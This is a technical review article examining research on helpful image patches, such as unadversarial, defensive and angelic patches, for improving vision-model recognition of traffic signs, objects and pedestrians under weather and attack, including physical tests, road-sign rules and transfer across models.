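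A QR code is the most direct kind of label. Researchers made one for each ImageNet class, pasted it onto the pictures of that class, applied the corruptions and tried to read the codes with Pyzbar, a free code reader. The codes did much worse than unadversarial patches. The smallest standard QR code is a grid of 21 by 21 squares. In a patch 50 pixels wide, each square is little more than two pixels across, so moderate blur can make the code unreadable. A network may still respond to what remains of a blurred unadversarial patch.

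The comparison is a little harsh on QR codes. As described, the test measures whether the reader can decode the code, so an unreadable code counts as a failure even if an ordinary classifier could have recognised the object. A practical system could use the code when it is readable and the classifier otherwise. If $q$ is the share of codes that the reader can decode and $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining pictures, the combined accuracy is

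$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

If half of the codes are readable and a classifier that is right 40% of the time handles the rest, the combined system is right 70% of the time. This would make it a stronger alternative to a helpful patch than the code alone. Salman and colleagues criticise QR codes because the whole system fails when something hides the code, but a backup classifier would largely solve that problem.

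They also used photographs as patches. For each class, they pasted onto the test pictures a small copy of the training picture with the lowest loss, meaning the one that the model recognised most confidently. This did worse than an optimised patch, and a randomly chosen training picture did worse still. Optimisation finds patterns that affect the model more strongly than a real example does, even one that clearly shows the class to a person. Similarly, the computed toaster sticker did better than a picture of a toaster.

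In the last of these tests, Salman and colleagues gave each class a fixed pattern of random noise and trained a new classifier on pictures that carried the patterns. The patterns are unrelated to the objects, so the classifier has to learn which class each one represents. Although it was trained for this purpose, the classifier did consistently worse under corruptions than an unchanged model with optimised patches.

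One likely reason is that the new classifier learned the codes from undamaged pictures. Random noise is mostly fine detail, which blur removes and which is hard to tell apart from other noise. An optimised patch uses features that the model already recognises in many photographs, and those may survive damage better.

These comparisons suggest that a helpful patch works well only if it carries the label in a form the model recognises easily, even when part of the label is missing. The comparisons don't show that the patch makes the model better at recognising the object.

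### Markers made for machines

Roboticists have long attached machine-readable labels to objects. AprilTags are a common example of fiducial markers, which are fixed patterns used as reference points for finding a position or measuring a distance. Salman and colleagues say that the orientation of these markers can be uncertain, that their accuracy falls at some viewing angles, and that cameras can detect them only at short range.

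A marker also needs software designed to detect it. An unadversarial patch works with a model not trained to use it, and the model can still recognise the object if the patch is out of view. These are real advantages, but Salman and colleagues argue for them without an experiment. Their tests include QR codes but not AprilTags, which are designed for recognition by cameras on moving robots and would probably be harder to outperform.

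A road authority's choice between a patch and a marker depends on whether carmakers are willing to install software that reads markers. A car without this software can't use a marker, but every car with a reader for a published standard can use the same one, whatever the weights of its image-recognition model. A patch requires nothing from carmakers, but its pattern has to suit models that the authority may never have seen. If a patch mainly supplies the label, a marker does the same with a code that engineers can specify and check.

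### Two tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would run the models on the defensive patches without the objects. Researchers could fill the inside of each frame with black, grey, random noise or a photograph of something outside the ten classes, then measure how often the model predicts the frame's class. They would need to repeat this under all the corruptions, applying each corruption last.

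Random guessing would score 10%. A score near 10% would mean that the frame helps only in combination with an object, as Wang and colleagues believe. If the score were near 84%, the frame alone could account for almost all of the accuracy they measured under corruptions. The experiment would need only 800 pictures, with ten frames on one plain background, each under 16 corruptions at five intensities.

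The other test would put each frame around objects of the nine other classes at every level of damage. On clean pictures, the model might name the object's class most of the time, as it did with unadversarial patches. As the damage increases, the object provides less evidence, and at some point the model may start to name the frame's class more often than the object's. A designer could use that point to judge how bad the weather can get before a patch on the wrong object, placed there by mistake or on purpose, usually determines the model's answer.

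## Placing patches on signs, objects and people

In most of the experiments described so far, software pasted the patch onto a photograph in the exact colours the optimisation had produced. A patch on a real object has to work after being printed, from different distances and angles, and in changing light. Physical tests of helpful patches have been small. Most found an improvement, but mainly at close range or with weather effects that software added afterwards.

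### From the file to the street

Yang printed 22 contrasting colours and photographed them at several distances, in different light and at different times of day, to measure how much colours change between the screen and a photograph. These measurements made the colours in simulated pictures of the redesigned signs more realistic.

Distance is a bigger problem for a thin frame. If a camera image is $N$ pixels wide and covers an angle $\phi$, an object of width $s$ at distance $d$ takes up about

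$$n = \frac{N s}{2d\tan(\phi/2)}$$

pixels. Suppose the image is 1,920 pixels wide, the camera covers 60 degrees, and the sign with its frame is 60 centimetres wide. If the frame has the same proportions as the two-pixel frames on CIFAR-10 images, each of its sides takes up a sixteenth of the total width. The table compares it with one square of Yang's grid of three by three colours, which covers the whole sign:

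| Distance | Framed sign | One side of the frame | One square of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 998 pixels | 62 pixels | 333 pixels |
| 10 m | 100 pixels | 6 pixels | 33 pixels |
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 1 pixel | 7 pixels |

At 50 metres, the frame is too thin to show a pattern across its width, although its colours can still vary along its length. The grid would still be easy to see. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so a patch that works only in the last few metres would help too late.

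A flat patch also looks narrower from the side, and at 60 degrees from straight ahead it appears half as wide. A branch or a parked van can hide a small sticker completely, but part of a frame around the sign will probably stay visible as long as the sign does.

The effect of wear on patches is largely unexplored. None of the tests below used a patch that had spent months outdoors, where sunlight fades ink and dirt covers it. Most of the patches were ordinary paper prints, while real traffic signs have a surface that reflects headlight beams back to the driver.

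Cost is one reason why the physical tests are small. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) describes real-world tests of patches as exceptionally costly and synthetic pictures as unrealistic. As a compromise, it provides photographs of more than 14,000 traffic signs, with the geometric and lighting changes needed to paste a patch onto each one realistically. REAP was a tool for studying adversarial patches, but researchers could also use its photographs to test helpful ones.

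### A frame around a traffic sign

Wang and colleagues tested their defensive patches on three campus signs: a speed limit of 20, "no entry" and "go straight or left". They computed the frames using GTSRB, the German traffic sign dataset, and printed them on an office laser printer. They photographed each sign under normal conditions, in snow, with changed brightness and with an adversarial patch stuck on it.

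For each combination of sign, condition and type of patch, they took nine photographs, from three distances and three directions. One photograph is therefore worth 11 percentage points in their results. The percentages are easier to judge when converted back to numbers of correctly labelled photographs:

| Condition | No patch | Unadversarial patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (of 27) | 16 | 14 | 19 |
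| Snow (of 27) | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Changed brightness (of 27) | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Adversarial patch (of 27) | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| All (of 108) | 51 | 46 | 75 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 26.86 percentage points, but this is measured against the unadversarial patch, which did worse than no patch. Compared with the bare signs, the defensive patch led to correct recognition of 24 more photographs, a gain of 22 points.

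The defensive patch did better than no patch in all 12 combinations of sign and condition, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure luck. But in six of them the difference was a single photograph. The nine photographs in each group also show the same sign with the same printed frame, so they provide less evidence than photographs of nine different signs would.

In snow, the model failed to recognise only two of the 16 bare signs it had recognised under normal conditions. Most of the errors on bare signs were unrelated to the weather, and probably occurred because the campus signs or the photographs differed from the German pictures the model had learned from. Yang's classifier, by comparison, labelled 99% of ordinary GTSRB pictures correctly.

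Accuracy with the defensive patch also varied a lot between signs. The model recognised "no entry" in 33 of 36 photographs, "go straight or left" in 24, and the speed limit in only 18, which is too few for a road authority to rely on.

The camera was between half a metre and one metre from the sign. A photograph taken that close keeps nearly all the sign's detail, so the test doesn't measure how well a car would recognise the sign from across a junction. The test also used only ResNet models, and ResNet was one of the four source architectures in the digital experiments.

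In the digital tests, it is unclear whether the frame stayed clean while the object was damaged. The physical test removes this doubt if the snow was in front of the camera, because anything between the camera and the sign also covers the frame. The main text doesn't explain how the researchers produced the snow, so it may have been added by software.

### Stickers on household objects

Salman and colleagues used a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog carton. They printed the unadversarial patch for each class on a home inkjet printer, at two and a half times its original size, and fixed it to the top of the object with clear tape. They then photographed each object with a mobile phone in 18 poses, with and without the patch, and had an ImageNet ResNet-18 label the pictures:

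| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog carton | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Warplane | 67% | 83% |

Overall, the patches raised the number of correct labels from 27 to 48 out of 72. The racing car accounts for 11 of the 21 gained. Excluding the car, the taped-on paper patches still raised accuracy considerably, from 43% to 61%. A caption in the paper gives 27% accuracy for the car without a patch, a discrepancy probably due to one photograph.

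These results are encouraging because the researchers reused the patches they had made for the ImageNet tests. The setting was also harder than the one for the defensive patches, because the model chose between 1,000 classes and the stickers were at an angle in many poses.

However, the researchers photographed the objects in ordinary conditions, without snow, fog or attacks. The experiment therefore tests whether a patch survives printing and helps with unusual poses, but not whether a printed patch helps in bad weather.

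Unadversarial patches clearly helped recognition of the household objects in one study but slightly harmed recognition of the traffic signs in the other, and the difference is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues' version had also done badly in digital tests when it had to work with four models at once, and the same problem may have affected the printed signs.

### Full textures in simulated weather

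A texture stays visible from every side, but applying one to a real aircraft or lorry would mean repainting or wrapping the whole surface. Salman and colleagues tested their textures only in Microsoft's AirSim simulator.

The tests used four vehicles: a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck. The software placed each vehicle at five locations in a simulated city and photographed it from a 10 by 10 by 10 grid of camera positions around each one, giving 5,000 views in each condition. The simulator produced the snow and fog as part of the scene, so they lay between the camera and the texture as real weather would.

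The classifier recognised all four vehicles more often with the unadversarial texture, in both clear and bad weather. Visibility in the simulator was poor, so the researchers also tried a plain white jet to see whether any brighter surface would help. The white jet did worse than the standard one, so a brighter colour alone doesn't explain the improvement.

According to the main text, the researchers computed the textures on a ResNet-50, but according to the appendix, the classifier in the simulator was a ResNet-18. If both are correct, the textures also worked on a second network, though one with a very similar design.

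The second simulation measured whether a drone landed successfully. A downward-facing camera photographed the landing pad, and a ResNet-18 estimated how far the drone was from the pad in two horizontal directions. The researchers trained this model on 80% of 20,000 simulated images and kept the rest for evaluation. They then computed a texture for the pad that reduced the model's errors.

A simple controller turned each estimate into a flight command. If $e(t)$ is the estimated distance to the pad in one direction, the commanded speed was

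$$v(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

with both constants set to 5. The first term moves the drone towards the pad, and the second responds to how fast the distance is changing. The drone repeats this process with a new photograph until it is above the pad.

Recognition errors matter more when a drone is landing than in a test on separate pictures. If fog makes the model's estimate wrong by half a metre, always in the same direction, the drone ends up half a metre off centre, because the controller stops correcting when the estimated distance reaches zero. With the unadversarial pad, the drone landed faster and more reliably, including in heavy simulated weather.

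A landing pad is also an unusually good place for a texture because it is flat, its owner controls the model, and the camera always approaches from above. A delivery company would still need to test whether a painted pad works as well as a simulated one after it has been rained on and scraped by landings.

### Angelic patches for object detectors

In most of the studies above, the model names one object in a picture. A self-driving car has to find every pedestrian without knowing how many there are or where they are. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (2023), Si, Li and colleagues designed helpful patches for this task. Their main example is a pedestrian who wears a patterned raincoat to help third-party cars detect them in fog.

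A detector produces a list of boxes, each with a confidence score for a category such as "person". Its loss therefore has two parts:

$$J_{det} = J_{loc}(\hat b, b) + J_{conf}(\hat c, i)$$

$J_{loc}$ measures how far the predicted boxes $\hat b$ are from the true boxes $b$. $J_{conf}$ is high when the confidence scores $\hat c$ for the correct category $i$ are low. An angelic patch has to lower both, because a confident detection in the wrong place is of little use to a car.

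The method makes one patch for each category. It starts with a 16 by 16 square of zeros and goes through training photographs of the category. For each photograph, it pastes the patch onto every object of that category, runs the detector and takes the same kind of signed step as for an unadversarial patch, but to lower $J_{det}$. Si and colleagues call this the reversed fast gradient sign method, after a well-known attack that steps in the opposite direction. They suggest that someone might get the gradients by reverse-engineering the model in a car.

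The size of the patch depends on the object's box. Si and colleagues, in their supplementary material, explain that the software scales the patch to half the length of the box's shorter side and places it in the centre. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, with $w$ the shorter side, the patch covers

$$\frac{(w/2)^2}{wh} = \frac{w}{4h}$$

of the box. This is a quarter of a square box, but only a twelfth of the box around a standing person who is three times as tall as they are wide. Scaling the patch in this way imitates a print on a coat, which looks smaller as its wearer walks away. It may also help the detector judge the size of the object.

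In a crowd, one person's patch can cover part of another's. The software then updates each copy using only its visible part, because the hidden part doesn't affect the detector's output and so has no useful gradient. The researchers also removed every object whose box had a side shorter than 12 pixels, because a patch on such an object would be only a few pixels wide. Their results therefore leave out the most distant objects.

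### Detection under frost

Si and colleagues tested the patches on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with a box around each object. They chose seven categories that are easy to find in the real world: people, buses, cups, bottles, bowls, laptops and chairs. They used two detectors, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and SSD, which does both in one step.

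The researchers trained one kind of patch on pictures to which they added simulated frost after pasting the patch, and a second kind on clean pictures only. They tested both under the same kind of simulated frost, so only the results for the second kind show whether a patch helps against weather that its designer didn't plan for.

The main score, average precision, depends on how many objects the detector finds, how many false detections it makes and how accurate its boxes are. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The score averages results over ten minimum overlaps, from 0.5 to 0.95.

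The results for Faster R-CNN under frost, averaged over the seven categories, were as follows:

| Patch and measure | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Made with frost: average precision | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| Made with frost: average recall | 27.0 | 41.1 |
| Made without frost: average precision | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Made without frost: average recall | 26.6 | 37.9 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here averaged over the same levels of overlap. When the designer didn't know about the frost, the gain in average precision fell from 8.0 points to 3.5. The gain in recall fell less, from 14.1 points to 11.3. The patches made without frost therefore still helped the detector find many more objects, but did less to improve the ranking and accuracy of its boxes.

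Gains in individual categories varied widely around the average. With the patches made without frost, average precision rose by 8.3 points for chairs and 7.3 for people, but by only 0.1 for buses. With the patches made for frost, it rose by 15.5 points for laptops but only 1.0 for cups. Someone who wants to protect cyclists or road workers would have to test those categories separately.

Detection of small objects remained poor even with the patches. In MS-COCO, a small object covers less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which would include many distant pedestrians. Patches made for frost raised average precision on small objects only from 0.6 to 2.2, compared with a rise from 26.8 to 35.9 on large objects.

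Si and colleagues also took the patches made on clean pictures and tested them under 15 types of corruption, including fog and contrast changes. They found improvements for most types on both detectors. Some detailed results need checking. For Faster R-CNN, the supplement gives almost identical numbers for cups and people under fog, contrast and brightness, which must be a copying error. The frost averages are more trustworthy because they match the results for the seven categories.

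In another test, the researchers rotated, stretched and shifted the whole picture, including the patch. They had not trained the patches for these changes, apart from varying their size. The patches improved detection more than on pictures without these changes. This is encouraging for patches on clothing, which a camera will rarely see straight on.

### Displaced patches and printed ones

Not everyone will wear a raincoat with a patch on it, and a bag or scarf can push the patch out of place. Si and colleagues therefore tested patches on only some of the objects in each picture and, separately, at random positions within each object's box. The patches still improved detection in both tests, although the researchers had trained them at the centre of every object.

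The researchers then printed the patches and filmed a person, cups, bottles and laptops in four environments. The person sat down, did jumping jacks and stood partly hidden. The patches on cups and bottles were often strongly skewed, and the laptops appeared in extreme positions. The researchers kept each object's movements as similar as possible with and without the patch so that the two videos could be compared.

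The researchers filmed real patches, then used software to add frost to the finished frames, covering both the patch and the object. The patches were made for frost, so this experiment doesn't test a printed patch against unexpected weather. The table shows the average percentage of correct detections in the frosted videos across the four environments. A detection counted as correct only if the detector was more than 50% confident and placed the box accurately enough.

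| Object | Faster R-CNN, no patch | Faster R-CNN, patch | SSD, no patch | SSD, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4.9% | 35.7% | 4.4% | 20.5% |
| Person | 57.1% | 74.5% | 35.4% | 56.3% |
| Bottle | 35.0% | 76.3% | 7.7% | 50.9% |
| Laptop | 9.5% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 49.1% |
| Average | 26.6% | 55.8% | 14.5% | 44.2% |

The gain was about 29 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 30 for SSD. The patch improved detection under frost in 31 of the 32 combinations of detector, object and environment. In the other, the detector already found the person in every frame. These results are the strongest physical evidence for helpful patches because they cover several objects, places and viewing angles.

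Without added frost, the patch had less room to improve detection. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 96.9% to 97.3%, and SSD's from 81.2% to 87.9%. The patch occasionally made detection worse. In one environment, Faster R-CNN found the bare cup in every frame but the patched cup in only 89.5%.

The frames within a video are also very similar. The paper describes about 100 frames per video, but many of the percentages are multiples of one nineteenth or one twenty-fifth, which suggests that some settings had only about 20. Differences of a few points in a single environment therefore mean little, although the overall improvement is far too large to dismiss.

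Relying on the patch would still be risky for a pedestrian. Under frost, Faster R-CNN missed the patched person in about a quarter of frames and SSD missed them in more than 40%. In one environment, SSD found the person in only 8.5% of frames with the patch and in none without it. A car combines many frames and may also use radar or lidar, so a missed frame doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the test didn't include a complete driving system.

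### Detectors from different companies

A patch on a pedestrian's coat may have to work with several detectors, because cars from different companies may use different ones. Si and colleagues first made each patch using a single detector and tested it on others. Patches made using Faster R-CNN didn't work well on SSD, and vice versa. Across detectors, such patches helped with only some categories.

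The researchers expected this to be harder than transferring an attack, because a helpful patch has to improve both the category and the position of the box, while an attacker can hide a person by spoiling either one. Earlier work on wearable adversarial patches had failed to make even attacks work across detectors.

They solved this by training one patch on Faster R-CNN and SSD in turn. One signed step changes the patch to lower the first detector's loss, and the next lowers the second's. Each detector's steps tend to weaken patterns that help only the other, so the changes that remain should help both.

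They tested these patches on FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, three detectors that were not used to make them. Detection under frost improved considerably on all three in every category. Patches made only on Faster R-CNN had also raised recall on these detectors, but by less, and those made only on SSD had done much worse.

This is a real black-box result, and it required only one additional source detector. But the public versions of all five detectors were trained on MS-COCO. A carmaker's detector will have been trained on the company's own recordings, with different cameras and perhaps different categories, so the patches may help it less.

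### The person without a patch

A patch that makes one pedestrian easier to detect could make another harder to detect. Si and colleagues found no loss of performance on average, including on other objects in the scene. But they call for tests in more realistic settings to make sure that the patches don't interfere with detecting other things, such as pedestrians without patches.

This could happen because of how detectors remove duplicates. A detector often draws several boxes around the same person, then keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards others that overlap heavily with it. If one person stands behind another, the detector may treat their boxes as duplicates and keep only one. A patch that raises its confidence in the person in front could then make it report that person and discard the one behind.

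It is still unclear whether this happens often enough to matter. Researchers could film two people crossing a road together, first with no patches and then with a patch on one of them, and compare how often the detector finds the other person. An average over all objects could miss the effect, because gains for people with patches can hide losses for the few people standing near them.

### Reflective clothing and automatic brakes

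Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could also produce special clothing, camouflage and coatings, though they offer only simple examples. Road workers and cyclists already wear clothing designed to make them visible, but recent tests show that what helps human drivers see them can make them harder for a car to detect.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests vehicles in the United States, studied cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, three 2023 car models drove at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a track, with different clothing and three levels of street lighting. Two of the three models hit the dummy in most runs, and the results suggest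 that some systems can fail to detect pedestrians in reflective clothing.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports results that similarly differed between cars in 2025 tests by the American motoring organisation AAA. At night, high-visibility clothing made some systems better at avoiding a pedestrian, while others stopped detecting the pedestrian at all. As a group, the systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests.

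These results show that a change in clothing can help with one manufacturer's system and be dangerous with another's. They can't show how an angelic raincoat would perform, because reflective strips are not optimised patches. Anyone selling a helpful patch for clothing would have to test it on complete cars, at night and with the reflective strips that many workers must wear.

### What people can read and what the rules allow

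A traffic sign must remain clear to drivers. Unlike a sticker, a frame leaves the symbol uncovered, but a bright pattern next to the symbol could still distract people or make the sign look unofficial. Wang and colleagues didn't test this on drivers.

The best evidence comes from Shua and colleagues, who changed the symbols and colours of the signs themselves. They asked people online to identify 14 pictures of signs and analysed the answers of 108 participants. Average accuracy was 94% for standard signs, 93% for signs designed to resist adversarial patches and 90% for signs designed to resist faint noise. Only the difference between 94% and 90% was statistically significant.

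These results probably overstate how well drivers would understand the new designs. Participants saw a key to all seven signs before they started, chose each answer from a list and were not driving. A driver who meets an unfamiliar sign at a junction has a second or two to understand it. The study suggests that people can learn modest changes quickly, but this may not apply to a computed frame full of small coloured shapes, which is a different kind of change.

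Official rules may be a greater obstacle than legibility. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), a chapter in the California transport department's manual of signs and road markings, covers "scanning graphics" that support automated driving. It requires them to be invisible to the human eye and to leave the sign as easy for road users to recognise as before. The requirement applies to scanning graphics of any type, so it would probably rule out a visible defensive frame on a road sign in California.

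The same chapter recommends changes that help machines without adding patterns for them, such as consistent sign designs, less clutter, lane lines at least six inches wide and electronic signs with a suitable refresh rate. It also notes that a sign's condition and uniformity affect how well automated systems can read it. A programme of patches would need to make sure that a mix of framed and unframed signs didn't cause cars to misread them. California adapted its manual from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) national manual, which also has a part on automated vehicles.

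As of December 2026, no road trial of a helpful patch appears to have been published, and no commercial product appears to use one. The closest product idea is a two-dimensional barcode for road signs developed by 3M, which makes sign materials. The barcode uses a different part of the light spectrum, so drivers see an ordinary sign while a suitable camera reads the code. This design could satisfy a rule like California's.

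## Transfer to models the patch was not made for

A patch that works only on the models it was made for is poorly suited to traffic signs. Cars from many manufacturers pass the same sign, and each manufacturer has its own recognition model. Manufacturers also update and replace these models, while a sign may stay up for many years. Even if a road authority could obtain every carmaker's weights, the models its patches were made for would soon be outdated.

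### Why a patch can help one model and harm another

Models trained on similar pictures learn some of the same features. If a patch for a stop sign contains large red areas with white strokes, most sign-recognition models will probably respond to it. But the optimisation does not favour shared features. It produces any pattern that lowers the source model's loss, including patterns that work only on that model.

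Such quirks seem to be common. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) computed artificial "words", lists of numbers that take the place of a word in a model's input, to represent visual concepts. Most worked only on the model they were made for, and these resembled adversarial perturbations. The paper found good solutions close to every ordinary word it started from. If there are as many solutions for patches, optimising on a single model will usually produce one that suits only that model.

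A patch can also cover part of the picture, which removes information for every model. Suppose a patch raises the correct class's lead over its closest rival by 1 through features that other models also use and by 5 through quirks of the source model, but lowers it by 2 by covering part of the object. The lead grows by 4 on the source model but shrinks by 1 on another model, where the quirks have no effect. It could shrink further if the unfamiliar pattern raises the second model's score for a different class.

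These side effects mostly help attackers. If a model labels 93% of pictures correctly, most of the answers a random disturbance could change are already right, so the disturbance will usually lower accuracy. An adversarial patch can therefore transfer partly by accident, while a helpful patch has to make up for the lost accuracy before it improves anything.

### Defensive patches made on one model

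Wang and colleagues made a separate set of CIFAR-10 patches on each of their four models and tested every set on all four. The paper lists the results for each pair of models. The averages below are calculated from that list, in per cent:

| Patch and model | Clean | Corruptions | Light attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.3 | 52.0 | 82.3 | 41.0 |
| Defensive patch on its source model | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.7 | 87.6 |
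| Defensive patch on the other three | 77.2 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 23.8 |
| Unadversarial patch on the other three | 72.1 | 37.0 | 61.7 | 21.2 |

The defensive patch lowered accuracy in all four conditions when used on models it was not made for. For example, a patch made on VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.65% to 84.03%, about tripling its errors, and its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 51.51% to 39.08%. Every picture carried the patch for its correct class, so these errors don't come from mismatched patches.

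Across 12 pairs of different models and four conditions, accuracy was lower with the defensive patch than without it in 46 of 48 comparisons. The two exceptions were small. A patch made on ResNet-50 raised ShuffleNet-V2's accuracy by 2.6 points under corruptions, and one made on ShuffleNet-V2 raised VGG-16's by 1.3 points under the patch attack. The paper probably swapped some of the no-patch results between ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3, but correcting this would not change the count.

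The defensive patch beat the competing unadversarial patch in 46 of the 48 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues base their claim of better transfer on this lead. They report an average improvement of 10.51 points under corruptions for patches made on ResNet-50, but this figure matches the average over all four models, including ResNet-50. Over the other three, the lead is 9.99 points. Both figures measure a lead over a patch that did worse than no patch in all 48 comparisons. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier data-end defences for being counterproductive on black-box models, but their own single-model patches usually have the same fault.

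The choice of source model made little difference. For each of the four source models, the average accuracy of other models on clean pictures was between 76.1% and 78.1%. Accuracy varied much more with the model being tested, from 68.6% for VGG-16 to 86.6% for ResNet-50. This limits what a road authority can do, because it can choose the source model but not the models in passing cars.

Some of the harm may come from the frame covering nearly a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image. The published tables don't include results for a plain grey frame of the same size, which would measure this effect. The harm might be smaller on a real sign, where the frame could go around the sign instead of over its edge.

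If these averages applied to traffic, an authority could work out how many cars would need the source model for the patch to be worthwhile. Let $q$ be the share of cars that have it. Under corruptions, the patch raises average accuracy if

$$94.0\,q + 43.9\,(1-q) > 52.0$$

which is true when $q$ is above about 16%. In clear conditions, the same calculation gives about 71%, because there is little to gain and much to lose. Most cars pass most signs in reasonable weather, so the second threshold matters more. An average can also hide the fact that the patch would make some manufacturers' cars less reliable so that others could improve.

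### What the loss terms add on other models

Wang and colleagues designed the merging loss, $L_c$, to improve transfer. To test it, they made patches on ResNet-50 alone and tried them on the other three models. Averaged over those models, accuracy in per cent was:

| Patch made on ResNet-50 | Corruptions | Light attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_t$ only | 29.2 | 52.9 | 18.6 |
| $L_t$ and $L_c$ | 35.9 | 57.7 | 19.2 |
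| $L_t$, $L_c$ and the class prior $L_p$ | 47.7 | 70.1 | 23.6 |
| No patch | 52.1 | 81.1 | 36.8 |

$L_c$ raised accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. The gain was largest on ShuffleNet-V2 under corruptions, from 32.37% to 43.03%. Accuracy fell only on ShuffleNet-V2 under the patch attack, by 0.1 percentage points.

But the class prior, which Wang and colleagues introduced to protect against varied damage, improved transfer more than $L_c$ did. Under corruptions it added 11.8 points, compared with 6.7 for $L_c$. This may be because the prior brings in a second network, and a pattern that has to work with two networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The second network, VGG-19, is a close relative of VGG-16, but that similarity does not seem to explain the improvement, since MobileNet-V3 gained more from the prior than VGG-16 did (15.7 points against 12.3).

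The full method on ResNet-50 appears both in this ablation and in the main table of model pairs, and the two sets of results differ by up to 3.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these numbers vary. The larger gains in the ablation are well above 3.2 points, but the gain from $L_c$ under the patch attack is only 0.6 points. Even with every part of the method, average accuracy was lower with the patches than on bare pictures.

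### Patches made on several models

The obvious way to improve transfer is to make the patch using more source models, so that a pattern useful to only one of them has less influence. For their main results, Wang and colleagues tested their four-model patches on the same four models used to make them, so those results don't measure transfer.

The paper claims that patches improve as the number of models used to make them grows from one to four, and that they also perform better on unseen models. It refers readers to its supplement for details, but the file posted as the supplement on the conference website is the manuscript submitted for review, which repeats the claim without giving numbers for unseen models. The claim may be correct, but neither document states which models were unseen or whether accuracy on them rose above the level without a patch. Someone with the released code could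 settle this by making patches on three of the four models, testing them on the fourth, and repeating this with each model left out in turn.

Attack researchers already run tests of this kind. *CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, made patches on six source models and tested them on a seventh. *TPatch* (2024) made patches on three networks of one family, either VGG or ResNet, and tested them on five other classifiers. The average success rate was 38% for patches made on the VGG models and 46% for those made on the ResNets.

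The best comparable result for helpful patches is still that of Si and colleagues, whose two-detector angelic patches also helped three other detectors.

### Adversarial patches across detectors

Adversarial patches have a longer record of transfer tests, and the early results conflict. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that patches made to hide people also worked on detectors they were not made for. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that patches made for the YOLOv2 detector failed on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which have very different designs. On YOLOv3, a close successor, they succeeded only 10% to 14% of the time.

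Patches generally transfer more easily between models with similar architectures. *IAP* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers, reports that transfer depends on how similar the two models' architectures are and on their relative sizes. Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that patches made on larger detectors transferred better than those made on smaller ones. Newer attacks also work across quite different designs. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) transferred in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN.

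Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, used a strict measure of success. They counted an image as successfully attacked only if at least one person in it had no overlapping detection box at all. They made each patch on one detector and averaged the results over eight sets of pictures, seven of them from driving. The table shows results for patches made on YOLOv2, compared with patches of random noise:

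| Detector that sees the patch | Random noise | Patch made on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16% | 71% |
| YOLOv3 | 17% | 50% |
| YOLOv4 | 18% | 31% |
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 47% |
| SSD | 18% | 50% |

The random patches show how much damage comes from covering part of a person with a meaningless pattern. The optimised patch did considerably more damage on every detector, so much of its effect on unseen models must come from its particular pattern. It also worked on detectors released in 2023 and 2024, years after YOLOv2 came out in 2017. It hid at least one person from YOLOv8 in 38% of images, from RT-DETRv2 in 42% and from YOLO11 in 45%.

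Some of these attacks worked better on other models than on the one they were made on. A patch made on SSD succeeded in 51% of images on SSD and in an average of 63% on the seven other detectors in the main test. With defensive patches, by contrast, accuracy under corruptions was always at least 38 points higher on the source model than on any other. This fits the idea that accidental side effects help an attacker and hinder a defender.

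Cao and colleagues also found that a patch must transfer to new pictures as well as new models. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that a well-known early patch made on YOLOv2 reduced that detector's average precision to 2.7%, and Faster R-CNN's to 39.4%. When Cao and colleagues tested the same attack on their own pictures, YOLOv2's average precision was 76.3%, only slightly lower than the 81.7% with random noise. Pedestrians in driving pictures are often small and far away, and earlier researchers had mostly tested on lower-resolution pictures of people. A road authority would face both problems, since cars differ in their cameras and their models.

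Cao and colleagues needed only one source detector because they kept the patch from depending on that detector's exact responses. Following an earlier attack, they made random changes inside the network, cut pieces out of the patch and altered the pictures during training. These techniques should work whether the optimisation raises or lowers the loss, so makers of helpful patches could use them too.

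Another approach gives up some control over individual pixels. *AngleRoCL* (2025) compared patches optimised pixel by pixel with patches from an image generator that had learned a general concept of a pattern that works from many angles. The pixel-by-pixel patches did well on the detector they were made for and poorly on others, while the generated ones remained effective on both. A generator tends to produce shapes and colours found in ordinary pictures, and different models are more likely to have learned these than the fine patterns that suit a single network.

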